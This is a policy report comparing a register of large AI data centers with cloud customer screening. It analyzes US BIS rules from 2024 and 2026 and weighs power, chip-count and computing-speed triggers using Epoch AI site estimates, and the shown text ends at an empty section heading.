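# Registering large AI data centers as an alternative to screening cloud customers

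## What a register of AI sites is, and how it differs from screening cloud customers

A register of AI sites is an official list of the large facilities that house AI computers. Whoever runs a facility above a certain size must report to a government how much power it has, which chips it holds, who operates it and who its tenants are. Governments that want to know where large-scale AI work happens can also use customer screening, which requires companies that rent out computers to find out who is renting them. This is also called "know your customer", or KYC, after a similar duty on banks.

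Site registers and customer screening both depend on AI hardware being bulky. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while computing hardware is physical, so officials can detect and count it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large building with a heavy power supply. Their options for monitoring this hardware include mandatory reports from cloud companies and AI developers on the computing used for training, and an international registry of AI chips. A chip registry would track each chip wherever it went, whereas customer screening tracks accounts and a site register tracks locations.

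### How an AI campus is put together

The basic part of an AI data center is the accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Servers hold the accelerators, and racks hold the servers. Accelerators joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job form a computing cluster. A data center may hold several clusters, or one cluster among a lot of ordinary equipment for websites and banking. The data center also has transformers, cooling equipment, batteries, diesel generators and fences. A campus is one or more of these buildings on one site, planned and powered together.

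Data center size is usually measured in electrical power, because operators rarely publish the speed of their hardware. IT power is the electricity that the computers can draw, while facility power also includes cooling and other overhead. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, puts a typical new data center at about 20 megawatts (MW) and estimates that it could host about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. A server with eight H100s needs up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 20 MW can power about 1,961 servers, or 15,686 chips.

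That sum treats all 20 MW as IT power. Pilz and Heim also report that overhead takes 10 to 40 percent of a data center's electricity, though the best sites get it down to about 5 percent. If the 20 MW is facility power, 12 to 18 MW reaches the computers, which is enough for roughly 9,400 to 14,100 chips. An official who doesn't know which kind of power a filer meant by "20 MW" could overestimate the number of chips by as much as two-thirds.

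Even an accurate figure for IT power is only a rough guide to how much computing a site does, because newer chips do more work per watt and hardware seldom runs at full capacity. Pilz and Heim add that AI clusters use much the same buildings and servers as general-purpose ones, so outsiders have trouble telling them apart unless they know which chips are inside.

### Four roles at one site

A register is hard to design mostly because a campus has four roles, which may be split among up to four companies or all held by one. The landowner or developer holds the site and puts up the buildings. The facility operator runs the building, its power and its cooling from day to day. The chip owner bought the accelerators, and the compute user runs its AI work on them.

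Pilz and Heim sort the industry by three of these layers (infrastructure, hardware, use) and find four common arrangements. The table adds a fifth, the build-to-suit campus, which one company builds to a single tenant's needs and leases to that tenant for years.

| Arrangement | Landowner and facility operator | Chip owner | Compute user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own data center | The company | The company | The company |
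| Colocation | Colocation company | Tenant | Tenant |
| Cloud in its own building | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud customers |
| Cloud in a colocation building | Colocation company | Cloud company | Cloud customers |
| Build-to-suit campus | Developer, sometimes with a separate operator | Tenant, or a cloud company | Usually one AI company |

In colocation, a data center houses equipment that belongs to its tenants. The landlord supplies space, power, cooling, network connections and guards, and the tenant installs its own servers. A tenant may rent a few racks in a shared room or a whole building. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that colocation companies hosted 30 to 50 percent of the world's hardware, and their tentative impression was that large AI clusters were mostly in data centers that the chip owners ran themselves. A cloud customer, by contrast, owns neither the building nor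 the chips, and usually does not know where either is.

### Customer screening and the American proposal of 2024

The main American text on screening cloud customers is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed on January 29, 2024 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that handles export controls. Two presidential orders led to the proposal. The first, from January 2021, concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can catch up. The second, from October 2023, added the concern that the same people might rent enough computing power to train an AI model that would help them.

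The duty would fall on American sellers of "infrastructure as a service", which means computing capacity on which customers run software they choose. It would also cover American resellers, but not foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A provider could keep a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent checking program, and would have to end the relationship within 30 days of evidence that the reseller did not.

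Each provider would collect a name, an address, the means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to reach the account from every prospective customer, including Americans. It would have to verify only the foreign customers, and could use documents or other evidence so long as it could form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. If the customer was a company, the provider would do the same for its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who exercises substantial control over it or holds at least 25 percent of it. The provider would keep its records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

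The provider would keep most of this information, and law enforcement could request it later. The Commerce Department would receive a description of the checking program and a yearly certification, including the number of times verification had failed. A provider would have to report a customer to the government without being asked only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign person was using its machines to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. It would also have to report the existence of the training run. The Bureau postponed defining "large", though it suggested that the definition might depend partly on the amount of computing. Violations could bring civil penalties, or criminal penalties if the provider acted knowingly.

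Some of the companies and groups that commented on an earlier notice, in 2021, doubted that identity checks would work, since skilled attackers know how to get past them. Most expected substantial costs. Commenters also told the Bureau that providers normally asked for an email address and a way to pay but had no common practice beyond that, so the proposal would have been a real change for at least some providers.

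In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed going further by having cloud companies also record and verify domestic customers who use computing at the scale of the most advanced AI. They argued that providers can probably tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much computing the job has used. Their unit of oversight is the legal entity, which they explicitly put ahead of the physical location.

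The 2024 proposal seems never to have become a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, describes it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the October 2023 order behind the AI-training reports, but the 2021 order on foreign hackers was still in place.

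Customer checks came into American law through export control instead. A chip-export rule published in January 2026 requires buyers to use rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access to the chips (Federal Register, 2026). A much broader rule followed in November. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Until then, under the Bureau's guidance, the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, because the seller ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

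The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This threshold is roughly the computing speed of 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

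Suppliers must find out whom the data center serves. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the Bureau expects them to keep records of the data center's customer checks, including who owns or controls the customers. If the data center will not supply the information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

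This control is customer screening that also takes the site into account, because the Bureau measures the threshold at a single data center or across linked ones. But the Bureau counts computing sold to a particular class of customer, so a data center of any size that serves nobody in that class has no reason under this control to apply for a license.

### Where screening finds nobody to screen

Screening cloud customers requires a provider and a customer whom the provider might not know, but many of the largest AI sites lack one or the other.

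Under the 2024 proposal, nobody would have collected information about a company that builds its own campus and trains its own models there on its own accelerators, because it has no cloud provider. Much the same is true of a company that puts its own servers in a colocation building. The Bureau's definition covers services in which the customer does not manage or control the underlying hardware. A colocation tenant does control it, so on a plain reading the landlord is not a provider.

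If one well-known American AI company leases a whole campus and a cloud company owns the chips, the 2024 definition does apply, since it includes "dedicated" machines that serve a single customer. The cloud company would record its tenant's name and address, but because the tenant is American, it would not have to verify them or send the federal government anything about the tenant. Even a stricter rule that covered domestic customers would mostly yield a name already made public in a press release. Outsiders would still not know the number and type of chips, the power behind them, the date they start work, or whether anyone else shares the site.

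Heim and colleagues note that some leading AI firms run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company. They argue that an AI firm should not escape the rules by calling its use internal or by failing to name itself as a customer, so they would count a company that supplies itself as a compute provider. This would formally cover these firms, but screening is valuable because it involves a second party with its own records and liability, and a company that screens itself has no second party. The rule would then amount to a duty on the owner of a large cluster to report its own activity, and a government that requires this might reasonably ask for the facts about each site.

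### The parts of a site register

Any such register needs five things: a trigger, a filer, a list of contents, some way to check them, and penalties.

The trigger is the size above which a site must register. Lawmakers can set it in megawatts, number of chips or computing speed, and must decide whether it applies to a site as planned, as built or as running. A trigger in megawatts alone would cover many sites that do little or no AI work. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had about 140 data centers above 100 MW (range 110 to 225), and they thought that only a small fraction of sites large enough to host a large AI cluster actually did.

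The filer is the company that must register the site. If one company is the landowner, operator, chip owner and compute user, it files. If different companies hold these roles, the landowner has the lease, the operator has the electricity meters, the chip owner has the purchase records and the network layout, and only the compute user knows for certain what the machines are doing. A government can require one company to file and the others to give it their information, or it can require each to file its own part and then match the filings.

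The simplest register would list each site's location, power, chips, operator and tenants. It should give IT power, or both power figures, for the reason shown in the 20 MW example. It could list chips as a count by model or as H100-equivalents, which express a mix of accelerators as the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Such a register would hold nothing about which models a company trains or how it tests them. The Bureau of Industry and Security sought that kind of information when it proposed, later in 2024, that companies report their large clusters. Lawmakers must also decide how often filers update their entries and whether the public or only officials may read them. Tenants' names and chip counts are commercial secrets at many sites, and an exact list of where the most valuable computers are would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services.

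Officials check a filing against evidence that the filer does not control, such as a utility's records, a chip seller's invoices, satellite pictures or an inspector's findings. A site is easier to check than a cloud account because it stays in one place and an official can visit it.

Penalties have to cover companies that never file as well as those that file false information. The 2024 cloud proposal is a partial model, since it would have penalized a provider for failing to set up its program, failing to certify it each year, or failing to report a training run that it knew or should have known about. For a register, the law also has to say whether the operator or its tenant is responsible when the operator files a wrong chip count that the tenant supplied.

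## When a site must register: megawatts, chip counts and computing speed

At a site that holds only Nvidia H100s, triggers of 130 MW, 100,000 accelerators and 10^20 operations per second are nearly the same. A server of eight H100s draws 10.2 kW, so 100,000 H100s draw about 128 MW. Each H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 of them.

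Few sites look like that. Owners buy chips from several makers and generations, so the three measures rank sites quite differently. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, a research group that works out the size of AI data centers from satellite pictures, permits and company statements. Globaia republished them in September 2026.

| Site | IT power | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
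| Alibaba, Zhangbei, China | 169 MW | 213,211 | 31,885 |
| CoreWeave, Norway | 42 MW | 20,096 | 50,773 |
| Firmus, Melbourne, Australia | 41 MW | 18,400 | 46,488 |
| Microsoft, San Antonio, Texas | 47 MW | 25,713 | 45,174 |
| xAI, Atlanta, Georgia | 17 MW | 12,448 | 11,470 |

A registration threshold of either 100 MW or 100,000 accelerators would cover only Alibaba's site, which has less computing speed than three of the other four sites. A threshold of 50,000 H100-equivalents would cover only the site in Norway, which has a tenth as many chips as Alibaba's and a quarter as much power.

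### Power

Power is the easiest figure to get because others besides the facility operator have it. The utility knows how large a connection it has sold, and local officials usually hold a permit for the diesel generators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that such a permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Builders often size the generators for the site's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites they increasingly install much less backup capacity.

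The rule should count power from every source, because the utility doesn't always know how much power a site uses in total. About two-thirds of the giant data centers that companies proposed in 2025 would rely on the grid alone, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), and the rest plan to generate some of their own electricity. A trigger that counted only grid power would miss a site with its own gas turbines.

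A registration threshold in megawatts should count capacity rather than consumption. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so a 50 MW site may average only 30 to 40 MW. Regulators must also specify whether the threshold applies to IT power or facility power. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times elsewhere. At those ratios, a threshold of 50 MW of facility power equals about 42 MW of IT power at the first group of companies and 36 MW elsewhere.

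The main fault of a power trigger is that it also covers sites with little or no AI. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could enforce AI treaties, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that a steady 10 MW load could come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine as easily as from an AI cluster. They cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated total of 10,275 MW. A register limited to data centers would exclude smelters but might still include cryptocurrency mines.

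A data center can also change use. Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to AI in early 2025, when it had 319 MW, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). With a 100 MW trigger, Prometheus could have been on the register well before it became an AI site, and a regulator looking only at power would not have noticed the switch. Lawmakers could count only the power that feeds accelerators, but the utility does not know that figure, and in a colocation building the operator may not either, so power would lose its main advantage as a trigger.

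### Number of accelerators

A trigger based on the number of accelerators leaves out ordinary data centers, provided the rule lists which chips count. American export controls already specify which chips they cover, and Scher and Thiergart expect an international agreement to do the same in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

Chips on the list differ enormously in speed. The H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has about 0.15 of an H100's speed at 8-bit precision, while the newer B200 has about 2.5 times an H100's speed. One B200 is therefore as fast as about 17 H20s, which is why Alibaba's site is so large by chip count but so small by computing speed. By January 2026 the H100's share of Nvidia's AI revenue had fallen below 10 percent, and the newer B300 brought in more than half, according to The Decoder's *Global AI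 compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A trigger of 100,000 chips written with H100s in mind would now let a site with 99,000 B300s, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents, go unregistered.

A rule that counts chips must define "chip". Nvidia sells a "superchip" called the GB200, which contains two B200s, and a rack called the GB200 NVL72, which holds 36 superchips and so 72 B200s. Epoch AI has found that when people in the industry mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 B200s. A filer could honestly count superchips instead and report half the true number.

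The chip owner's purchase records and the seller's invoices both give the chip count, but they show who bought the chips more readily than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only about 15 percent of the total. A site register would supply the missing addresses for sites large enough to have to register.

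### Operations per second

A site's computing speed has to be calculated, because no meter displays operations per second. The chip owner can do this in minutes by multiplying the number of chips of each model by the peak speed on the maker's data sheet and adding up the results. The total is a theoretical maximum, and real work runs slower, but it puts different chips, such as the H20 and the B200, on one scale.

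The number of chips needed to reach a computing-speed threshold depends on the number format. An accelerator can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which have twice as many binary digits and are more precise. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. The threshold of 10^20 operations per second in the American cluster-reporting proposal of 2024 therefore equals about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or about 50,500 at 8 bits.

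| Operations per second | H100s at 16-bit | H100s at 8-bit | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 101 | 51 | 0.06 to 0.13 MW |
| 10^18 | 1,010 | 505 | 0.6 to 1.3 MW |
| 10^19 | 10,100 | 5,050 | 6 to 13 MW |
| 10^20 | 101,000 | 50,500 | 64 to 129 MW |

All four speeds appear in treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. One proposal would start licensing at 10^17 and forbid anything above 10^19. Another would start licensing at 10^18 and forbid anything above 10^20. A third would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which is two servers that together draw about 20 kilowatts.

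Nvidia's data sheets normally list speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips over zeros and doubles the printed figure, although Epoch AI believes that most training of leading models does not use it. If a filer used the H100's printed 8-bit figure, 10^20 operations per second would come to only about 25,300 chips. A rule that sets the threshold only as "10^20 operations per second" can therefore be read in at least three ways, and the highest resulting chip count is four times the lowest. The rule should name the precision and exclude sparsity.

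The choice of precision is a matter of judgment. Epoch AI measures at 8 bits because most leading training runs now use that format, though it says companies are more likely to use 4-bit numbers when running finished models. American export controls mostly avoid the choice by using "total processing performance", which multiplies the speed by the number of bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits. A register could use the same unit, which companies that handle export licenses would already know.

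A June 2026 table from Epoch AI lists nine sites with between 50,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, including Oracle's at Batam in Indonesia and several of Google's in the United States. All nine would have to register under a trigger of 10^20 operations per second measured at 8 bits, but none would if the same trigger were measured at 16 bits.

### How triggers drift

Newer chips do more work per watt, so a fixed registration threshold covers different sites over time. Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, is a useful example because its buildings are the same size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated on September 3, 2026, lists five buildings with about 79 MW of IT power each. Buildings 4 and 5 are projections, as Google had cleared the land but not started construction as of May 2026.

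| Building | Starts work | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The campus now has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 840 per MW. In 2028 it would have 904,000 on 395 MW, or 2,290 per MW. At those averages, 50 MW holds 42,000 H100-equivalents now and would hold 114,000 in 2028, while the power needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 119 MW to 44 MW. A fixed power threshold would therefore let sites have more computing without registering over time, while a fixed speed threshold would cover sites that use less power. The new buildings would hold more computing per megawatt than the campus average, with about 254,000 H100-equivalents per 50 MW in Building 5.

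The choice of trigger also affects when a site must register, as Omaha shows. Google would have had to register the campus in April 2024 under a trigger of 50 MW of IT power, and in November 2024 under a trigger of 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. The campus reached the same number of operations at 16 bits only around the end of June 2026, 19 months after it did so at 8 bits.

The estimates for 2028 are uncertain. In its June 2026 table, Epoch AI put Omaha's current capacity at about 140,000 H100-equivalents with three buildings, and its final capacity at 320,000 with all five, the last opening in July 2027. By September it had raised the current figure by about 40 percent, nearly tripled the final one, and moved completion back a year. The delay probably explains part of the increase, because Epoch AI estimates a building's chips from what its owner is likely to be buying when the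 building opens.

Other evidence suggests that computing per MW is rising more slowly than in the Omaha projection, which has it growing 2.7-fold in two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in hardware efficiency at roughly 40 percent a year, which would double computing per MW over the same period. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months and its power every ten, which together imply a similar rate of about 43 percent a year. At 40 percent, the power needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would still fall by about half, from 119 MW to about 61 MW, in the two years a law may take to pass.

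Sites are also growing, so over time a fixed trigger covers sites further behind the largest. The leading sites in mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI estimates that by late November 2026, Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, had about 1,475,000. A trigger of 100,000 would have covered only the leading sites in mid-2024, but it would now cover sites with 7 percent of the leader's computing power.

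Whether lawmakers should raise the trigger depends on what they want the register for. If they want to follow the leading AI companies, the trigger should rise with the size of the largest site, perhaps as a fixed share of it. If they worry about what anyone could build with a given amount of computing, they have reason to keep the trigger constant or even lower it, because better algorithms cut the computing that a dangerous model needs, as Koopmanschap and Barten stress. A trigger set in megawatts would have to fall just to keep covering the same amount of computing. To cover the 42,000 H100-equivalents that 50 MW at Omaha holds today, it would have to be about 18 MW in 2028.

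A law could fix the unit of measurement and let an agency set the threshold each year. The agency would also have to publish a conversion table, since the owner of a new chip cannot tell whether to register until the chip has an official H100-equivalent value. The drawback is that builders plan campuses several years ahead and would not know for certain whether a project will have to register.

### How many sites each trigger would cover

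The only broad counts by facility power date from 2023, when Pilz and Heim gave 70 percent confidence ranges for data centers of every kind. The counts by computing speed come from Epoch AI's June 2026 table and include only the AI sites Epoch tracks.

| Trigger | Sites worldwide | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | All data centers, 2023 |
| 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | All data centers, 2023 |
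| 100 MW | 110 to 225 | All data centers, 2023 |
| 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit | At least 34 | Tracked AI sites, 2026 |
| 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit | At least 24 | Tracked AI sites, 2026 |

Existing and proposed energy registers in Europe and the United States have thresholds of 500 kilowatts, 10 MW and 50 MW. If the number of data centers falls smoothly with size, the 2023 figures imply roughly 5,000 sites above 500 kilowatts and 200 above 50 MW. These interpolated counts could easily be off by half.

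All the 2023 figures are probably too low now. Pilz and Heim expected to have missed many smaller company-owned sites and many in China. Data centers worldwide also used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. In the United States, S&P Global (2026) puts the grid power supplied to large cloud, leased and cryptocurrency-mining data centers at about 64.4 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 level. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts another 84 data centers of more than 100 MW that companies proposed in the first half of 2026, more than half the number of that size that Pilz and Heim thought existed in 2023.

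The counts by speed needed two corrections. The first removes Alibaba's Zhangbei site from the 25 that the June table shows above 100,000 H100-equivalents. The table lists it at about 130,000, but the September data that Globaia republished lowers that to about 32,000. The revised entry lists H20 chips, and since the estimate depends on the chip model, an outsider who guesses the wrong model can be wrong by a factor of four. The second correction adds CoreWeave's site in Norway, which is missing from the June table and just passes 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits.

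Epoch AI also misses sites. By December 2026 it estimated in its published methodology that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing (range 30 to 79 percent). If the missing sites were as large as the tracked ones, about 50 sites in total would exceed 10^20 at 16 bits, or 80 if coverage were only 30 percent. Both figures are likely too high, because the group looks for the largest sites first. In September 2024 only Colossus 1, an earlier SpaceXAI campus in Memphis, was near the threshold. If builders keep to the schedules in the June table, about 40 tracked sites will exceed it by the end of 2027.

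A speed trigger of 10^20 would cover a few dozen sites worldwide, while a 10 MW trigger would cover many hundreds, most of which do little AI work. A regulator could combine the two by using power to decide which sites must answer a short question about accelerators, and requiring the full filing only from sites above a speed trigger.

Registering a few dozen sites may not be enough for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to stay in a few large data centers as long as nobody restricts them, but if governments ban such runs, a cheating state would have reason to spread the work over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. With H100s, such a site draws about 6 MW, which is below every trigger in the table except 0.1 MW. A company could also split a cluster to stay under a domestic trigger. But if the register is meant to show where the leading companies work, the largest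 sites matter most, and a high trigger seems defensible.

### Planned or installed capacity

Announcements are a poor basis for registering a site, because the register would include many sites where nothing has been built. The data firm Sightline Climate reported that as many as half of the data center projects due to open in 2026 could face delays, and that up to 11 GW of that year's capacity had no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

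If sites had to register only once their computers were running, some of the largest would be missing from the register until late in their development. Oracle's Stargate site in New Mexico had no working AI chips in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that the site will have 1,750 MW of IT power in 2028, more than any site has today.

The start of construction is a sensible middle point for registration. Epoch AI uses roughly the same test, listing a planned site only if work has begun and the site has a significant chance of completion. A typical build takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios, so filing at that stage would give officials about a year's notice. The filer would state the planned power, then report the installed chips as each building opens. Large sites change fast enough to need these updates. During November 2026, Epoch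 AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 MW.

A site can end up larger or smaller than planned, so registration should not depend on the planned figure alone. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025. A data center that switches to AI, as Prometheus did, may have buildings that were finished years earlier, so the rule also needs to apply when an owner installs enough accelerators in an existing building.

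### Whether a campus is one site

Google would never have to register its Omaha campus if a 100 MW trigger applied to each building, even when the five buildings together have 395 MW. If the trigger applied to the whole campus, Google would have had to register in November 2024. A trigger therefore needs a rule for adding buildings together.

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, run AI hardware, and share a chip owner or a facility operator. Its rule of thumb for "near" is under 10 kilometers, and the buildings need not share a network. In the New Albany Business Park in Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites close to where Meta is building Prometheus. A rule based only on location would merge the three competitors' sites into one entry.

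Projects that share an operator are also hard to classify as one site or two. At Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe is involved both in OpenAI's Stargate campus, where Oracle owns the chips, and in an expansion where Microsoft owns them. Epoch AI lists the two separately, though they could arguably count as one under its own definition. Counting them together for the registration threshold makes it harder for a developer to avoid registering by keeping each tenant below it, but separate entries in the register are more useful because officials want to know what each company has.

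Lawmakers could instead count only accelerators on the same fast network, which is a closer measure of what a single training job can use. This rule would leave out a campus with several separate clusters, which the owner could later connect without constructing a building. It would also require information about the network that usually only the chip owner has. Counting everything on the campus is cruder, but an official can check the total against a map and a property record.

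Shared buildings raise the same question on a smaller scale. xAI's Atlanta cluster occupies part of a colocation building, so the building's total power is a poor guide to the cluster's size, and the visible cooling equipment serves every tenant. A rule could count all the accelerators in the building together, in which case several small tenants might jointly put their landlord over the registration threshold, or it could count each tenant separately and exempt the landlord.

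## Proposals to register AI computing clusters

The American cluster-reporting proposal of 2024 seems to be the closest any government has come to drafting legal text for a register of AI sites. It never took effect, and the reports would have covered clusters, which do not always match sites.

### The order of 2023 and the rule of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. One clause directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that develop "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Under a second clause, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" would have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

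The Bureau of Industry and Security first sent a compulsory survey, on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In a September 11 notice in the Federal Register (2024), it proposed making this reporting a regular requirement. The notice defined a large cluster differently from the order.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
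| Event that creates the duty | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession of one, or planning to within six months |
| Place | Machines in a single data center | No condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Theoretical maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
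| Facts to report | Existence, location, total computing power | A notice, then answers to the Bureau's questions |

The order required a cluster to be inside one data center, so a list of clusters would have been close to a list of sites. Without that condition, two campuses joined by a fast enough link could count as one cluster. A campus with several separate networks would count as several clusters, and its owner would report nothing if each was below the threshold. The notice is unclear about which links between campuses count. The text of the regulation requires "data center networking", which may exclude long-distance cables, while the version on which the Bureau invited comments requires only "networking".

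Both definitions require the machines to be "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even if no cable joins them directly. An owner therefore can't use the lack of direct connections between most servers to claim that one cluster is several smaller ones.

Raising the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second would have narrowed the rule to newer AI hardware. Nvidia's H100 servers normally have 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth for each accelerator, while the previous generation had 200. An owner could have avoided the rule by installing slower links, though large training jobs would then have run less efficiently. The Bureau did not specify whether the 300 gigabits applied to each link, each accelerator or each server. A server with eight 200-gigabit connections, one for each accelerator, would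 be below the threshold on the first two readings and far above it on the third.

The Bureau defined computing speed more carefully. It excluded sparsity and stated that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which is how chip makers count. If a filer counted the pair as one, the threshold would rise from about 101,000 H100s to about 202,000 at 16-bit precision. But the Bureau did not specify the precision, so a filer could still choose between 16 bits and 8 bits.

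### Reporting an event or reporting a site

Whether a register includes existing clusters depends on how the reporting duty is worded. The order required a company that possessed a large cluster to report it, which would include a cluster it already had. The regulation instead refers to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster, which are one-time events. Read literally, this means a company that already owned a large cluster when the rule took effect would have nothing to report until it bought or built another. The Bureau's introduction to the rule suggests otherwise, since it includes companies that "have developed" large clusters among those that must file.

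Whether leasing a cluster gives a company possession of it is a separate problem, which depends on how the parties divide roles at a campus.

A filer would email the Bureau a notice by the 15th of April, July, October and January, including anything it planned for the next six months. A company planning in 2025 to take delivery of a large cluster on September 1 would mention it in its April and July notices and report the completed purchase in October. If it decided on the purchase only in late April and received the chips in June, the Bureau would not learn of the cluster until July.

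Officials would get less warning than if companies had to file at the start of construction, but a six-month plan is firmer than a building plan because the company has usually ordered its chips by then.

After reporting a cluster, the company would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. In the example, it would send the last confirmation in July 2027 and could then stop, even if the cluster was still running at full speed. The Bureau's introduction again differs from the regulation, since it describes companies filing for as long as they "meet the reporting requirements". Under the regulation as written, the government would build up a log of purchases and have to work out for itself which clusters still existed. To create a register of sites, lawmakers would need to require an entry for as long as a site holds the chips, and a notice when the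 owner sells, moves or retires them.

### The follow-up questions

In its quarterly email, a company would report little more than that it had, or planned, a reportable cluster or training run. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days, with a possible extension, to respond to requests for clarification.

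The rule lists the topics that these questions must address:

- training work on dual-use foundation models, under way or planned, and how the company protects it
- who owns and holds the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and how the company protects them
- the results of tests in which people try to make the models misbehave
- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

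These topics do not include a cluster's location or computing power, both of which the order required. They also leave out the facility's power supply, chip models, operator and tenants. The list is not exhaustive, so the Bureau could have asked about all of these, and it would have had to ask about at least location and computing power to carry out the order. But a company could not tell from the rule what it would have to disclose about a site. A company that owned a cluster and rented it to an AI developer would also receive questions about weights and tests that only its customer could answer.

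### Who was covered, and under what law

The duty would fall on "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. An American company would have to report a cluster that its branch ran in Norway. A foreign corporation that directly owned a cluster in Texas would not be covered, although most foreign companies would probably own one through an American subsidiary. Under a site register, the duty normally depends on where the building is.

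The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in September 2024. That fits public tracking of sites, which showed only Colossus 1 near the threshold at the time.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony to judge whether American industry can supply the national defense. The Bureau therefore had to present the rule as a study of the defense industry. It argued that makers of aircraft, signals equipment and security software would need advanced AI, and that the government needed to know how many companies had the models and the hardware. The Act also requires the government to keep the answers confidential, so the public would not have seen the list. Officials could have used the power to inspect premises to check filings, but the proposed rule has no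 inspection procedure.

It also sets no penalties of its own. Under section 705 of the Act, willfully failing to file is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford 50,000 accelerators, so the main deterrent would be the risk that prosecutors charge an executive.

### Objections to counting computing power

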